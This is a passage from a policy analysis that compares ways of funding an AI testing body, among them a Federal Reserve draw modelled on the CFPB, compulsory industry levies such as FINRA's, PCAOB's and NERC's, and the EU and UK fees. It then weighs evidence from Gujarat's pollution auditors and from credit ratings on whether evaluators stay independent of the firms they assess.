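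Shutdowns don't threaten the CFPB in the same way as other agencies, because its draw from the Federal Reserve has no expiry date. In late November 2026, negotiations in Congress were deadlocked, with much of the government's funding due to expire on 11 December, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

But the design never protected the bureau from a new statute, and it depended on a director who wanted the money. Between January 2025 and July 2026 the bureau's staff fell from 1,748 to 1,069. It began only one enforcement action between April 2025 and October 2026, compared with the usual 29 or so a year, according to Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (2026), citing the Government Accountability Office. The bureau's leaders had chosen different priorities. Lack of money can't explain much of this, since the bureau still had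 hundreds of millions in reserve when the decline began.

Congress was exercising democratic control when it cut the bureau's funding cap. Vought's refusal to request funding was closer to partisan capture because, on Aiken's reading of the law, Vought put the administration's wish to shrink the bureau ahead of a duty that Congress had given him.

A statute for an AI body could fix some of this by requiring the Federal Reserve to transfer a set amount every quarter without waiting for a request, and by specifying gross revenue as the source. A hostile director could still leave the money unspent or spend it on harmless research, so the choice of director matters at least as much as the formula. This is especially true since the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to dismiss federal trade commissioners, though the Court left a Federal Reserve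 governor in office while her case continues.

Self-funding also did not keep the CFPB's budget out of party politics. In June, Berry (2026) reported in *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding* that all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore the old funding. In November, Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, made permanent and independent funding for the bureau a priority for 2027. According to National Law Review's *Maxine Waters' Blueprint for the House Financial Services Committee* (2026), such a bill is unlikely to become law without support from Republicans and Trump. An AI consortium that copied the bureau's funding might well face the same opponents, even before it tested any AI models.

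### Whether an AI body has a claim on the money

Congress can legally fund an agency through the Federal Reserve even if the two have no special connection, because the Supreme Court's test requires only that the law identify the source of the money and its purpose. The political case was easier to make for the CFPB than it would be for an AI consortium, because the CFPB took over consumer protection work from other financial regulators. About half of its first 500 hires came from other agencies.

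Most AI testing has little to do with central banking. The Federal Reserve might reasonably pay to find out whether a model can break into payment systems or mislead the banks the Fed supervises, but it has no obvious reason to pay for research on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If Congress limited this funding to financial risks, the consortium would get a small budget and a strong incentive to describe all its work as financial.

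A draw on the Federal Reserve may also be less fair than a trust endowed by labs, because the companies that create the risk would not pay for studying it.

### The cost to the Treasury

Taxpayers would pay instead, although less visibly than through an appropriation. When the Federal Reserve's income exceeds its expenses, it pays dividends to its member banks, tops up a reserve fund if necessary and sends the rest to the Treasury. Every $100 million it gave an AI body would therefore leave the Treasury with $100 million less. The Congressional Research Service points out that the effect on the federal budget is the same as if the Treasury had paid directly.

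The Federal Reserve's accumulated losses would delay the cost to the Treasury of funding an AI body, but not eliminate it. The Fed has to recover those losses before it resumes payments to the Treasury, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to happen in fiscal 2030. If the AI body drew $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, the Treasury would lose no payments in those years, but the Fed would have to recover an extra $300 million before payments resumed. Legislators may find that delay convenient, which seems to me a reason to be suspicious of it.

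### The risk to the central bank

The sums would barely matter to the Federal Reserve. The CFPB's largest yearly draw, $729 million, was about 1 percent of the Fed's 2024 net interest loss, and $100 million for AI testing would be a much smaller share.

The bigger worry is the precedent this would set. The payday lenders' associations warned that Congress could fund any agency this way, and the Supreme Court's answer leaves Congress to restrain itself. An AI body would be a much less natural extension of the Federal Reserve than a consumer finance regulator. If Congress funded one from central bank income, supporters of medical research or border security could ask for the same, and the Federal Reserve would start to look like a second treasury. That would make the Federal Reserve's independence harder to defend on the ground that it needs freedom from politics to set interest rates.

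The CFPB dispute has drawn the Federal Reserve into fights unrelated to interest rates. Judges had to decide what counts as its earnings, and it had to pay an agency that the White House was trying to shrink. An AI body that angered a president or a large lab could cause similar disputes. However, there is little evidence of harm so far. The Federal Reserve has made transfers to the CFPB since 2010, its role is mostly to pay when asked, and nobody in the litigation showed that the transfers had affected monetary policy.

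### The five questions applied to a Federal Reserve draw

Congress sets the cap, and the director sets the amount within it. For an AI body, Congress could remove most of that discretion by setting a fixed transfer amount.

Congress can stop the payment by statute, and a director can reduce it by asking for less, as Vought did. Neither the Federal Reserve nor the labs can stop it on their own. If a higher court accepted the profits reading, a rise in interest rates could also cut off the money without anyone intending it.

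The Federal Reserve would gain nothing from lenient AI tests, which makes it a better funder in this respect than the labs or their insurers. Pressure for lenient tests would come from the administration that appoints the director. A president who wanted a new model released quickly might prefer a director who would not search thoroughly for reasons to delay it.

Income would grow slowly. Under the original 12 percent, the CFPB's cap rose by about 2.7 percent a year between fiscal 2013 and 2025. If a $100 million cap for AI testing grew at that rate, it would reach about $130 million after ten years. If testing costs rose by 10 percent a year, the work that $100 million paid for at the start would cost about $259 million by then. Congress could choose a faster-growing index, perhaps one based on the price of computing power and AI salaries, but that would be harder to define and easier for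 opponents to attack.

Federal Reserve funding is the steadiest source covered so far in most bad years. A stock market fall, a lab's bankruptcy or a government shutdown would not interrupt it. The right to keep unspent money also helps, since the CFPB survived for most of 2025 on its reserves. But Vought's first excuse for not requesting more money was that the CFPB had those reserves, so an AI body should have a written rule on how large its reserve should be and when its director must refill it.

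## Funding by compulsory levies on AI companies

Unlike a trust, a levy does not depend on a donor's goodwill, and unlike a draw on the Federal Reserve, it puts the cost on the industry that creates the risk. Frazier left levies off his list, but most of the 2026 proposals would have industry pay. Existing levies raise money dependably, although politicians have still found ways to influence the bodies they fund.

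### Why the 2026 proposals chose industry payment

Thomas supported levies because AI companies have plenty of money and congressional appropriations are unstable. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, made the conservative case in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). He argued that an AI body could finance its evaluators the way FINRA is financed, with money from the industry rather than from taxpayers.

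Neither Thomas nor Hassabis discusses a trust or the Federal Reserve. They started from FINRA and seem to have adopted its funding model along with its structure. In April, Thomas considered insurance as a form of regulation but thought it too weak to work alone. He pointed out that even the nuclear industry's pool of private insurers offers policies of only $500 million.

Nguyen and colleagues object that the closest analogy to companies funding their own evaluators is credit rating, in which bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. That arrangement damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits a lab that hires its own auditor better than it fits a levy, because a bond issuer could switch to a more generous agency, whereas a lab cannot choose who receives its levy. Nguyen and colleagues would still use only non-industry money to fund the specifications that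 define "safe" and "tested", but would have labs pay for shared testing equipment.

Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory organizations can play only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight. This objection applies more to self-regulation than to levies, since Congress can also let a public agency charge a levy.

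### The parts of a levy

A levy law has to settle who owes the money, what the charge is a share of (the base), who sets the rate, who approves the budget, and what happens to a surplus. It can start from the budget and divide it among the firms, as the car insurers' institute does, or it can start from a rate:

firm's levy = rate × firm's base

A budget-first levy raises the amount the body planned to spend, so when one company shrinks, the others pay more. A rate-first levy avoids this, but the body's income then rises and falls with the industry.

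Revenue is the easiest levy base to check because accountants already audit it. But most of Google's revenue comes from advertising, so the law would have to define AI revenue or charge Google for its search ads. A lab that trained powerful models but didn't sell anything would not pay the levy.

Such a lab would still owe money if the levy were based on the computing power used in training. But labs know far more than anyone else about how much they used. Training methods also keep getting more efficient, so a dangerous model may need less computing power every year.

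A fee for each model submitted most closely matches the amount of testing work. Drugmakers pay the US Food and Drug Administration more than $4 million for a new drug application that includes clinical data. A lab could avoid some fees by calling a new model an update. Congress renews the drug fees every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate goals that include how quickly the agency must finish its reviews. An AI testing body that had to negotiate similar goals with the industry might agree to test faster than it should.

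### Thomas's charge on computing providers

Thomas expected the companies that sell computing power to pass his proposed charge on to all their customers. The floor and ceiling in the statute would limit the total charge, whatever budget the supervisor approved:

floor × computing spending ≤ levy ≤ ceiling × computing spending

Thomas gave no percentages, but suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on computing, the floor is 0.05 percent and the ceiling is 0.2 percent. The levy would have to raise between $100 million and $400 million, and a business with a $10,000 computing bill would pay between $5 and $20 toward it.

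The floor is the best part of the design. Vought shrank the CFPB's income by asking for less than the law allowed, and a floor would stop a supervisor who disliked an AI body from doing the same by approving a tiny budget. But it guarantees only that the money is collected, and Thomas did not say what would happen to any money collected beyond the approved budget.

Thomas wanted this base for two reasons. It reaches foreign and open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) when they run on American servers, even if their developers have no US office to bill. It also reduces the leverage that any one developer gets from paying.

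Google, Meta and xAI run their own data centers. If a levy on computing applied only to sales between companies, a lab that owned its chips would pay less than a lab that rented them, so the law would need to put a price on the computing a company supplies to itself. Customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as a film studio rendering a cartoon, would also pay unless the law separated AI computing from other computing. The two are hard to meter separately because the same chips can do both.

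Spreading the cost across thousands of customers would also dilute the funders' influence less than it seems, because a few cloud companies would make most of the payments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own stakes in leading labs, so they would have many of the same reasons as the labs to complain about a damaging test result.

### What changes when only a few labs pay

In April, Thomas had wanted to charge the labs directly. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, but he expected an AI body to have perhaps a dozen.

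A lab can't simply refuse to pay a compulsory levy, but it can withhold the money while it sues, restructure itself to fall below the threshold for membership, or go bankrupt. A body with a budget of $100 million might have five payers, whose shares are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent. If the largest withheld its payment, the body would have to cut $40 million or charge each of the other four two-thirds more. FINRA, by contrast, loses about 0.03 percent of its fees when an average member stops paying, although its largest members pay much more.

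A small group also has more reason to lobby, which is Stigler's argument about concentrated industries again. Halving that $100 million budget would save the largest lab $20 million a year, while the same cut spread evenly over 3,200 brokers would save each about $16,000. Refunds have a similar effect, because a lab that pays 40 percent of the levy gets back 40 cents of every dollar the body doesn't spend on testing. But even $20 million is not much to a company that spends billions on computing, so a large lab would probably care more about a delayed release than about the levy.

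Levies on regulated companies have a bad precedent in American banking. The Office of Thrift Supervision got its funding from assessments on the savings banks it oversaw, and Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 percent of its revenue, according to a Senate subcommittee's 2011 report on the financial crisis. The agency's director called the bank his largest constituent. Examiners repeatedly reported serious problems at the bank, but the agency took little formal action until 2008. The bank collapsed that year, and Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

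Savings banks could also switch to another regulator by changing their charters, and the new regulator would then collect their assessments, so Washington Mutual probably had more leverage than its share of the revenue suggests. AI labs could not switch if the law created only one body, but a dominant lab might pay a much larger share than 15 percent.

The membership threshold determines how many firms share the cost. Thomas and Hoefer both want the government to set it, because incumbents could otherwise set it to suit themselves. A low threshold spreads the cost over more firms, but also brings in startups that can least afford to pay.

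### FINRA's fees, fines and rebates

Most of FINRA's money comes from fees based on each firm's gross income, number of staff, and trading activity. This is a rate-first levy, so FINRA's income rises and falls with the stock market. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1,623 million after rebates, well above the $1.3 billion budget that Thomas cited, because firms are earning more and trading more shares.

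FINRA's board, which includes industry and public members, approves the budget, the fees and any rebates, but the SEC also has a say over the fees. When the board wanted to raise them in 2024 because it expected costs to outpace revenue, it had to file the plan with the SEC (FINRA, 2024).

The forecast behind the increase was too pessimistic. FINRA returned $50 million of its 2024 fees, then announced in March 2026 that it would return $100 million of the roughly $1.4 billion it had collected in 2025. The second announcement came 17 months after FINRA had announced the increase (Barnes, 2026, *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*). The refunds don't show that the increase was dishonest, since nobody can predict trading volumes well, but a rate-first levy clearly needs a rule for surpluses as well as shortfalls.

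FINRA aims to break even over time and to keep a reserve. According to FINRA's *2024 Annual Budget Summary* (2024), it planned several years of losses to bring that reserve down to a minimum of one year's operating costs. Even that minimum would let a regulator operate for a year without income, whereas the CFPB's reserves were much smaller after Vought had refused for several months to request money.

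Fines are a sensitive source of income because a body that keeps them gains from finding violations. In 2025 FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines, equal to about 5 percent of its fees. Its rules allow it to spend fines only on certain purposes, such as capital projects needed to meet new legal requirements or rebuilding a depleted reserve. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* counts $84.9 million of eligible spending that year. The limits help, but Thomas acknowledges that critics still see a conflict of interest, and he would have Congress address it in the law creating an AI body.

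### Charging somebody other than the regulated firm

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Most of its income comes from an "accounting support fee". Public companies pay most of this fee, in proportion to their market value, and brokers pay the rest. The audit firms it inspects pay only minor fees.

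The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) spreads its cost over the thousands of companies whose auditors it oversees, even though four firms dominate the auditing of large companies. If it depended on those four firms for funding, each could threaten a large part of its budget. An AI levy could similarly charge businesses that use AI models, and these businesses often want honest tests of what they buy.

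The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can collect its fee easily because an auditor may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that hasn't paid. The board has no financial interest in the penalties it imposes, since the law sends that money to scholarships for accounting students. The SEC must approve the board's budget every year, and the budget determines the fee.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces standards for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves its budget. That budget exceeds $100 million a year, not including the costs of the regional bodies that help enforce the standards. NERC charges the utilities that deliver power to customers in proportion to how much electricity those customers use, and the utilities pass the charge on. American demand is roughly 4 billion megawatt-hours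 a year, so $100 million comes to about 2.5 cents per megawatt-hour, or around 25 cents a year for a typical household. NERC uses the penalties it collects to reduce later charges.

Thomas models part of his design on one of NERC's technical committees but doesn't mention the levy that funds NERC, which is the closest precedent for his computing charge. Both levies reach a huge number of customers through the companies that supply them. One difference is that utilities have meters, and state regulators decide which costs they can pass on, while nobody regulates the price of computing.

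### How politics reached them anyway

In May 2025 the House passed a budget reconciliation bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian advised in June that the provision broke the chamber's limits on such bills, which also stopped Tim Scott's plan to cap the CFPB's funding at zero. The fee had kept the PCAOB out of annual appropriations since 2002, but the board survived in 2025 because of a procedural rule, and an ordinary bill could still abolish it.

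The SEC then approved a budget of $362.1 million for 2026, about 9 percent less than the $399.7 million for 2025. The cut didn't require a change in the law or a vote in Congress. A smaller budget isn't in itself evidence of capture, since a regulator can become more efficient, but the case shows how much power the supervisor has under a budget-first levy. If the supervisor approves less, the charge falls automatically and every payer saves money, so few of them are likely to complain.

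Representative Lisa McClain's Restoring Accountability in Market Supervision Act would move FINRA's powers to write rules, examine firms and punish them to the SEC. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports that a House subcommittee discussed the bill at a hearing on self-regulatory organizations, but that it had seen little action since being referred to committee. The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 also called for abolishing FINRA.

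FINRA's funding gives it some protection against abolition. It examines thousands of firms at no cost to taxpayers, and if the SEC took over that work, Congress would have to provide the money or authorize a new charge. By contrast, cutting the CFPB's draw from the Federal Reserve eventually leaves more money for the Treasury. A levy can therefore make a body more expensive to abolish. Some brokers would apparently still welcome an SEC takeover. A technology executive who works with brokers told The Daily Upside that they would all prefer to report directly to the SEC, partly because it has fewer rules.

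### The EU's fee on the largest platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission already charges large online platforms and search engines an annual fee to cover the estimated cost of supervising them. The fee applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the total for 2023 was about €45 million. Each service's share depends mainly on its number of users, but no provider owes more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit from the previous year, so a company with €1 billion in profit pays at most €500,000.

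Under this cap, a company that made no profit pays nothing, however many users it has, and profitable companies pay its share. Meta complained about this. The same cap would work badly for AI because a lab that is still losing money can be among the most important to test. Basing the levy on revenue or computing would be fairer.

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had put its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general measure that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

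The court kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to set them properly, so the companies did not get their money back at once. An American levy would benefit from a similar rule, because otherwise a large payer could cut off the body's income by finding a mistake in the formula. US courts might also have to decide whether a levy is an unlawful tax if a private body sets its rate.

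### Britain's gambling levy

British gambling companies used to choose how much to give to research, prevent and treat gambling harm. Their licenses required a contribution but set no minimum, and some operators gave as little as £1. Most of the money went through a charity, GambleAware, and many researchers distrusted funding that the industry could reduce whenever it liked.

In 2005, Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy. They left it unused for two decades, while the industry raised its voluntary payments and argued that this made a levy unnecessary. AI labs that fund their own standards body could make the same argument.

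The compulsory levy began in April 2025. Gambling operators pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying winnings, and online companies pay the top rate because the government associates their products with more harm. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research.

The levy ended the free-riding and stopped companies from choosing who received their money. It also gave ministers more power, since the government sets the rates and decides who gets the money. For an AI consortium, this would replace a risk of industry capture with a risk of partisan capture, unless the law fixed the rate and named the recipient.

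### Fees in American AI legislation

The June draft from Trahan and Obernolte included a levy alongside its $100 million a year in authorized appropriations. Under the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), CAISI's director could charge fees to large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) and to the independent verification organizations that audit them. CAISI could spend the money in any year without a further appropriation, so the fees would count as self-funding even by Kruly's strict standard.

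Under the draft, the director "may" set fees but does not have to, and the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director. The fees could not exceed CAISI's costs, which leaves little room to build a reserve, and the section would expire after three years. Even with industry money, CAISI could not pay market salaries, because the draft caps staff pay at the vice president's salary, which is less than a third of the $1 million that Thomas thinks a top engineer costs.

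The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce who would license auditors and receive incident reports, but it mentions no fee to fund the office. Developers would hire the auditors themselves.

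Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to obtain a federal charter and using the charter fees to fund a new authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan is a framework, not yet a bill. An authority that depended on these fees would lose income when it refused a charter, which would give it a financial incentive to approve applicants.

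New York may be the first American government to charge AI developers for their own oversight. Its RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the amended version appears to require large frontier developers to pay a proportional share of the office's costs. The department already charges the banks and insurers it supervises. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and its summary lists the RAISE Act among the laws it targets. If this removed most of the office's duties, the charge would have little left to fund.

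### Levies and the five questions

Who controls the amount depends on the design. FINRA's board sets its own budget, the SEC approves the PCAOB's, and British ministers set the gambling levy rates. Thomas's floor and ceiling would limit both the body and its supervisor, so his version would be the strongest on this point once Congress sets the percentages.

No company can lawfully stop a levy on its own, but Congress can repeal it, a court can annul it, and a supervisor can reduce it where the law sets no minimum. If the levy has an expiry date, opponents don't need to repeal it, because it ends unless Congress renews it. Hoefer wants any compulsory AI regime to expire after five years unless Congress renews it. This would make legislators check whether the regime works, but the regime's funding would expire too.

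Labs would gain from lenient tests whether or not they paid the levy. Paying it gives them another reason to want a small budget and makes others more sympathetic when they ask for one. Cloud companies with stakes in labs have the same interest, but less strongly. Ordinary business customers have little to gain from lenient tests, so a charge they ultimately pay is safer, as long as the companies collecting it don't also help set the budget.

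Revenue from a levy can keep pace with a regulator's workload better than any of Frazier's three sources. FINRA projected revenue of $1.095 billion for 2022, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra anticipates decline in operating revenue this year* (2022), so the $1.623 billion for 2026 is growth of about 10 percent a year, partly from higher fee rates. Comparable growth was about 4 percent a year for the car insurers' institute and 2.7 percent for the CFPB's original cap. A levy set at a fixed percentage of computing spending would probably grow as fast as AI itself, so the ceiling would matter more than the floor.

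The same link reduces income in a bad year. FINRA's 2022 revenue projection was 5 percent below the previous year because trading and corporate filings had dropped, and an AI slump could be far steeper. A budget-first levy would in principle keep income steady, but if a lab that paid 40 percent of it went bankrupt, the remaining companies would face much larger bills just when they were short of cash. FINRA's target of holding a year's costs in reserve seems about right for a body with so few payers. To build that reserve, the levy would have to raise more than the body spends in its early years.

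## Separating who pays from who chooses the evaluator

A levy makes labs pay for testing without letting them pick the tester. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on AI auditing, would instead require testing and let each lab hire its own evaluator. This difference matters because, in an experiment in India, pollution auditors often wrote false reports when factories hired and paid them. The same auditing firms were much more honest when somebody else assigned and paid them.

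### Choosing, rewarding and dismissing

Restaurants often pay a fee toward their health inspections. This is fairly harmless because a restaurant can't choose its inspector, pay her more for a good grade or replace her after a bad one. A firm that has any of these powers can influence the results without asking for a false report.

A lab that chooses its own evaluator can bias the result before testing starts, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would put the chance of some accident at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percent. A lab that can guess their views from earlier reports can hire the one who would say 2 percent, which is less than half the average. Having more evaluators to choose from makes this worse, because the lowest of 20 honest estimates will usually be lower than the lowest of five.

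A lab's power to reward its evaluator affects the work even if the contract bans bonuses for a passing grade, because an evaluator who hopes to test the lab's next model has a reason to settle doubtful points in the lab's favor. The power to dismiss the evaluator matters most after a bad finding, because the lab can then start again with another.

A levy or a trust takes these powers away from a lab only if the body that receives the money also appoints the evaluators. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, so it starts with all three powers.

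### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits the factory three times, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, an auditing firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

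Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit these audits. They randomly put 233 into the new system for two years and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

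1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

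Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. These auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors had put 73 percent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Apparently the auditors were inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

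Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80 percent. Many firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so better auditors joining does not fully explain the change.

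About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution; the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

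Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behavior where plants had reason to fear penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

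### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the assignment, the central payment and the repeat checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is some evidence on its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else might have changed at the same time.

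They also had reasons to think the parts depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could take the higher pay and keep lying. With checks alone, auditors could still win business from plants by being known as lenient. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to cover the measurements. An AI law that adopted only one part, such as a flat fee, might therefore not achieve the 80 percent reduction.

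The failure of Gujarat's old audit system is probably the finding that applies best to AI. Gujarat already had licensed auditors, limits on repeat business and a regulator that could strike auditors off, but auditors still lied. Supporters of AI bills that rely on similar safeguards need a reason to expect better results.

This remedy would be harder to apply to AI. The colleges could measure the same chimney again, but two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model because its answers vary and there is no agreement on the best way to test it. An evaluator's pay could therefore depend on repeat checks only for tests that give consistent results across several teams.

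Gujarat also had 42 auditing firms in the first year. If only three organizations can test a frontier model properly, random assignment makes it easier for a lab to predict its evaluator, and the lab will soon be assigned the same one again. Each new evaluator would also need time to learn the lab's systems. Duflo and her colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a long time, which seems sensible for AI.

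Finally, plants knew the dates of their audits and could run their filters harder on those days. A lab could do something similar by giving evaluators an unusually cautious version of its model. Repeat checks would catch this best if they tested the version customers get.

### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They used to charge the investors who read the grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same four years later, according to Jiang and colleagues. The gap let the researchers compare an agency paid by issuers with one still paid by investors.

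*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's grades for the same bonds, so that changes in bond quality would not distort the result. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's grades were lower than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, either because it expected larger fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

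That pattern is hard to explain without the change in who paid, although nobody randomized the date of S&P's switch. It doesn't show that the earlier grades were more accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. Because the issuer both pays the agency and chooses it, the study also doesn't show which of the two raised the grades. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront. That made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a disappointing grade, but the issuer could still choose the agency.

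The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends having issuers pay for their credit ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But the same pattern would appear if an agency inflated every grade by the same amount, because its ranking would still be correct.

Rating agencies can be biased when investors pay them, too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules let some investors hold less capital against a bond with a better grade, so those investors wanted good grades for risky, profitable bonds. The same could happen if businesses that use AI paid for its testing and a passing grade protected them in court.

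### Who hires the verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two kinds of outside review. In one, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the results.

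Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether the safety plan itself is good enough. The bill requires the developer to "retain" one, so the developer chooses it and presumably pays it. The verification section doesn't mention payment, so it doesn't repeat the ban on paying by results. It also doesn't limit the developer's freedom to replace a verifier. The under secretary of commerce, who licenses verifiers, would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing where verifiers get their money, and these rules could fill the gap.

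The bill does make a bad report hard to hide. At least every six months, the verifier must send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, and must describe any limits on what it could see. The under secretary can order another assessment to check the findings. This resembles Gujarat's repeat readings, but the bill doesn't require a random sample. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

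Government money for this work is less certain. The only fee that the bill's audit and verification sections charge developers covers the cost of registering them, so it would not pay for repeat assessments. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### California's voluntary version

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes a voluntary framework under which a state agency will set requirements for verifiers' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. CIO Dive reports that a second law creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own standards for independence.

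An earlier version of SB 813, which the California State Assembly analyzed, defined a verification organization as an auditor that a state agency had designated for its expertise. The state would decide which auditors are qualified, but not which one tests a particular model. Because the framework is voluntary, developers that want an assessment will presumably choose and pay the verifier themselves.

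Developers' participation will depend on what they get in return. Weil criticized a version of the law that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. McNerney's office doesn't list a shield among the law's main features. Without a shield, a lab has less reason to look for a lenient evaluator, but also less reason to ask for an assessment at all.

Connecticut has created a pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it, so companies would still be tempted to shop for a lenient verifier.

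### Competition and revocable licenses

Supporters of licensed verifiers think competition will improve the tests. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the model, argues that any testing method Congress wrote into law would soon be out of date. Competing organizations could keep improving their methods, while the government would hold them all to the same goal of adequately reducing catastrophic risk. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensed verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law.

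Competition improves a product when buyers want a better one. Weil objects that a developer buying a certificate may want one that is easier to get, so verifiers will compete to be lenient. He doesn't claim that every developer would want this, and a lab worried about its own model might well pay more for a serious test. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and her colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices, but false reports still became common.

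Fathom responds that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's license. As written, the U.S. House bill makes this a serious threat, because a verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

The threat depends on somebody discovering the mistake. Suppose a lenient verifier passes a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. There is about a 95 percent chance of no catastrophe in the first five years, in which case the verifier looks as good as a strict one. Repeat assessments could expose the leniency sooner, but the under secretary would have to order them. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious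 injury.

A verifier that gets nearly all its income from one client also has little more to lose from revocation than from dismissal, since either would ruin it. It would worry most about whichever is more likely, so its honesty would depend on whether the government catches lenient verifiers more often than labs replace strict ones.

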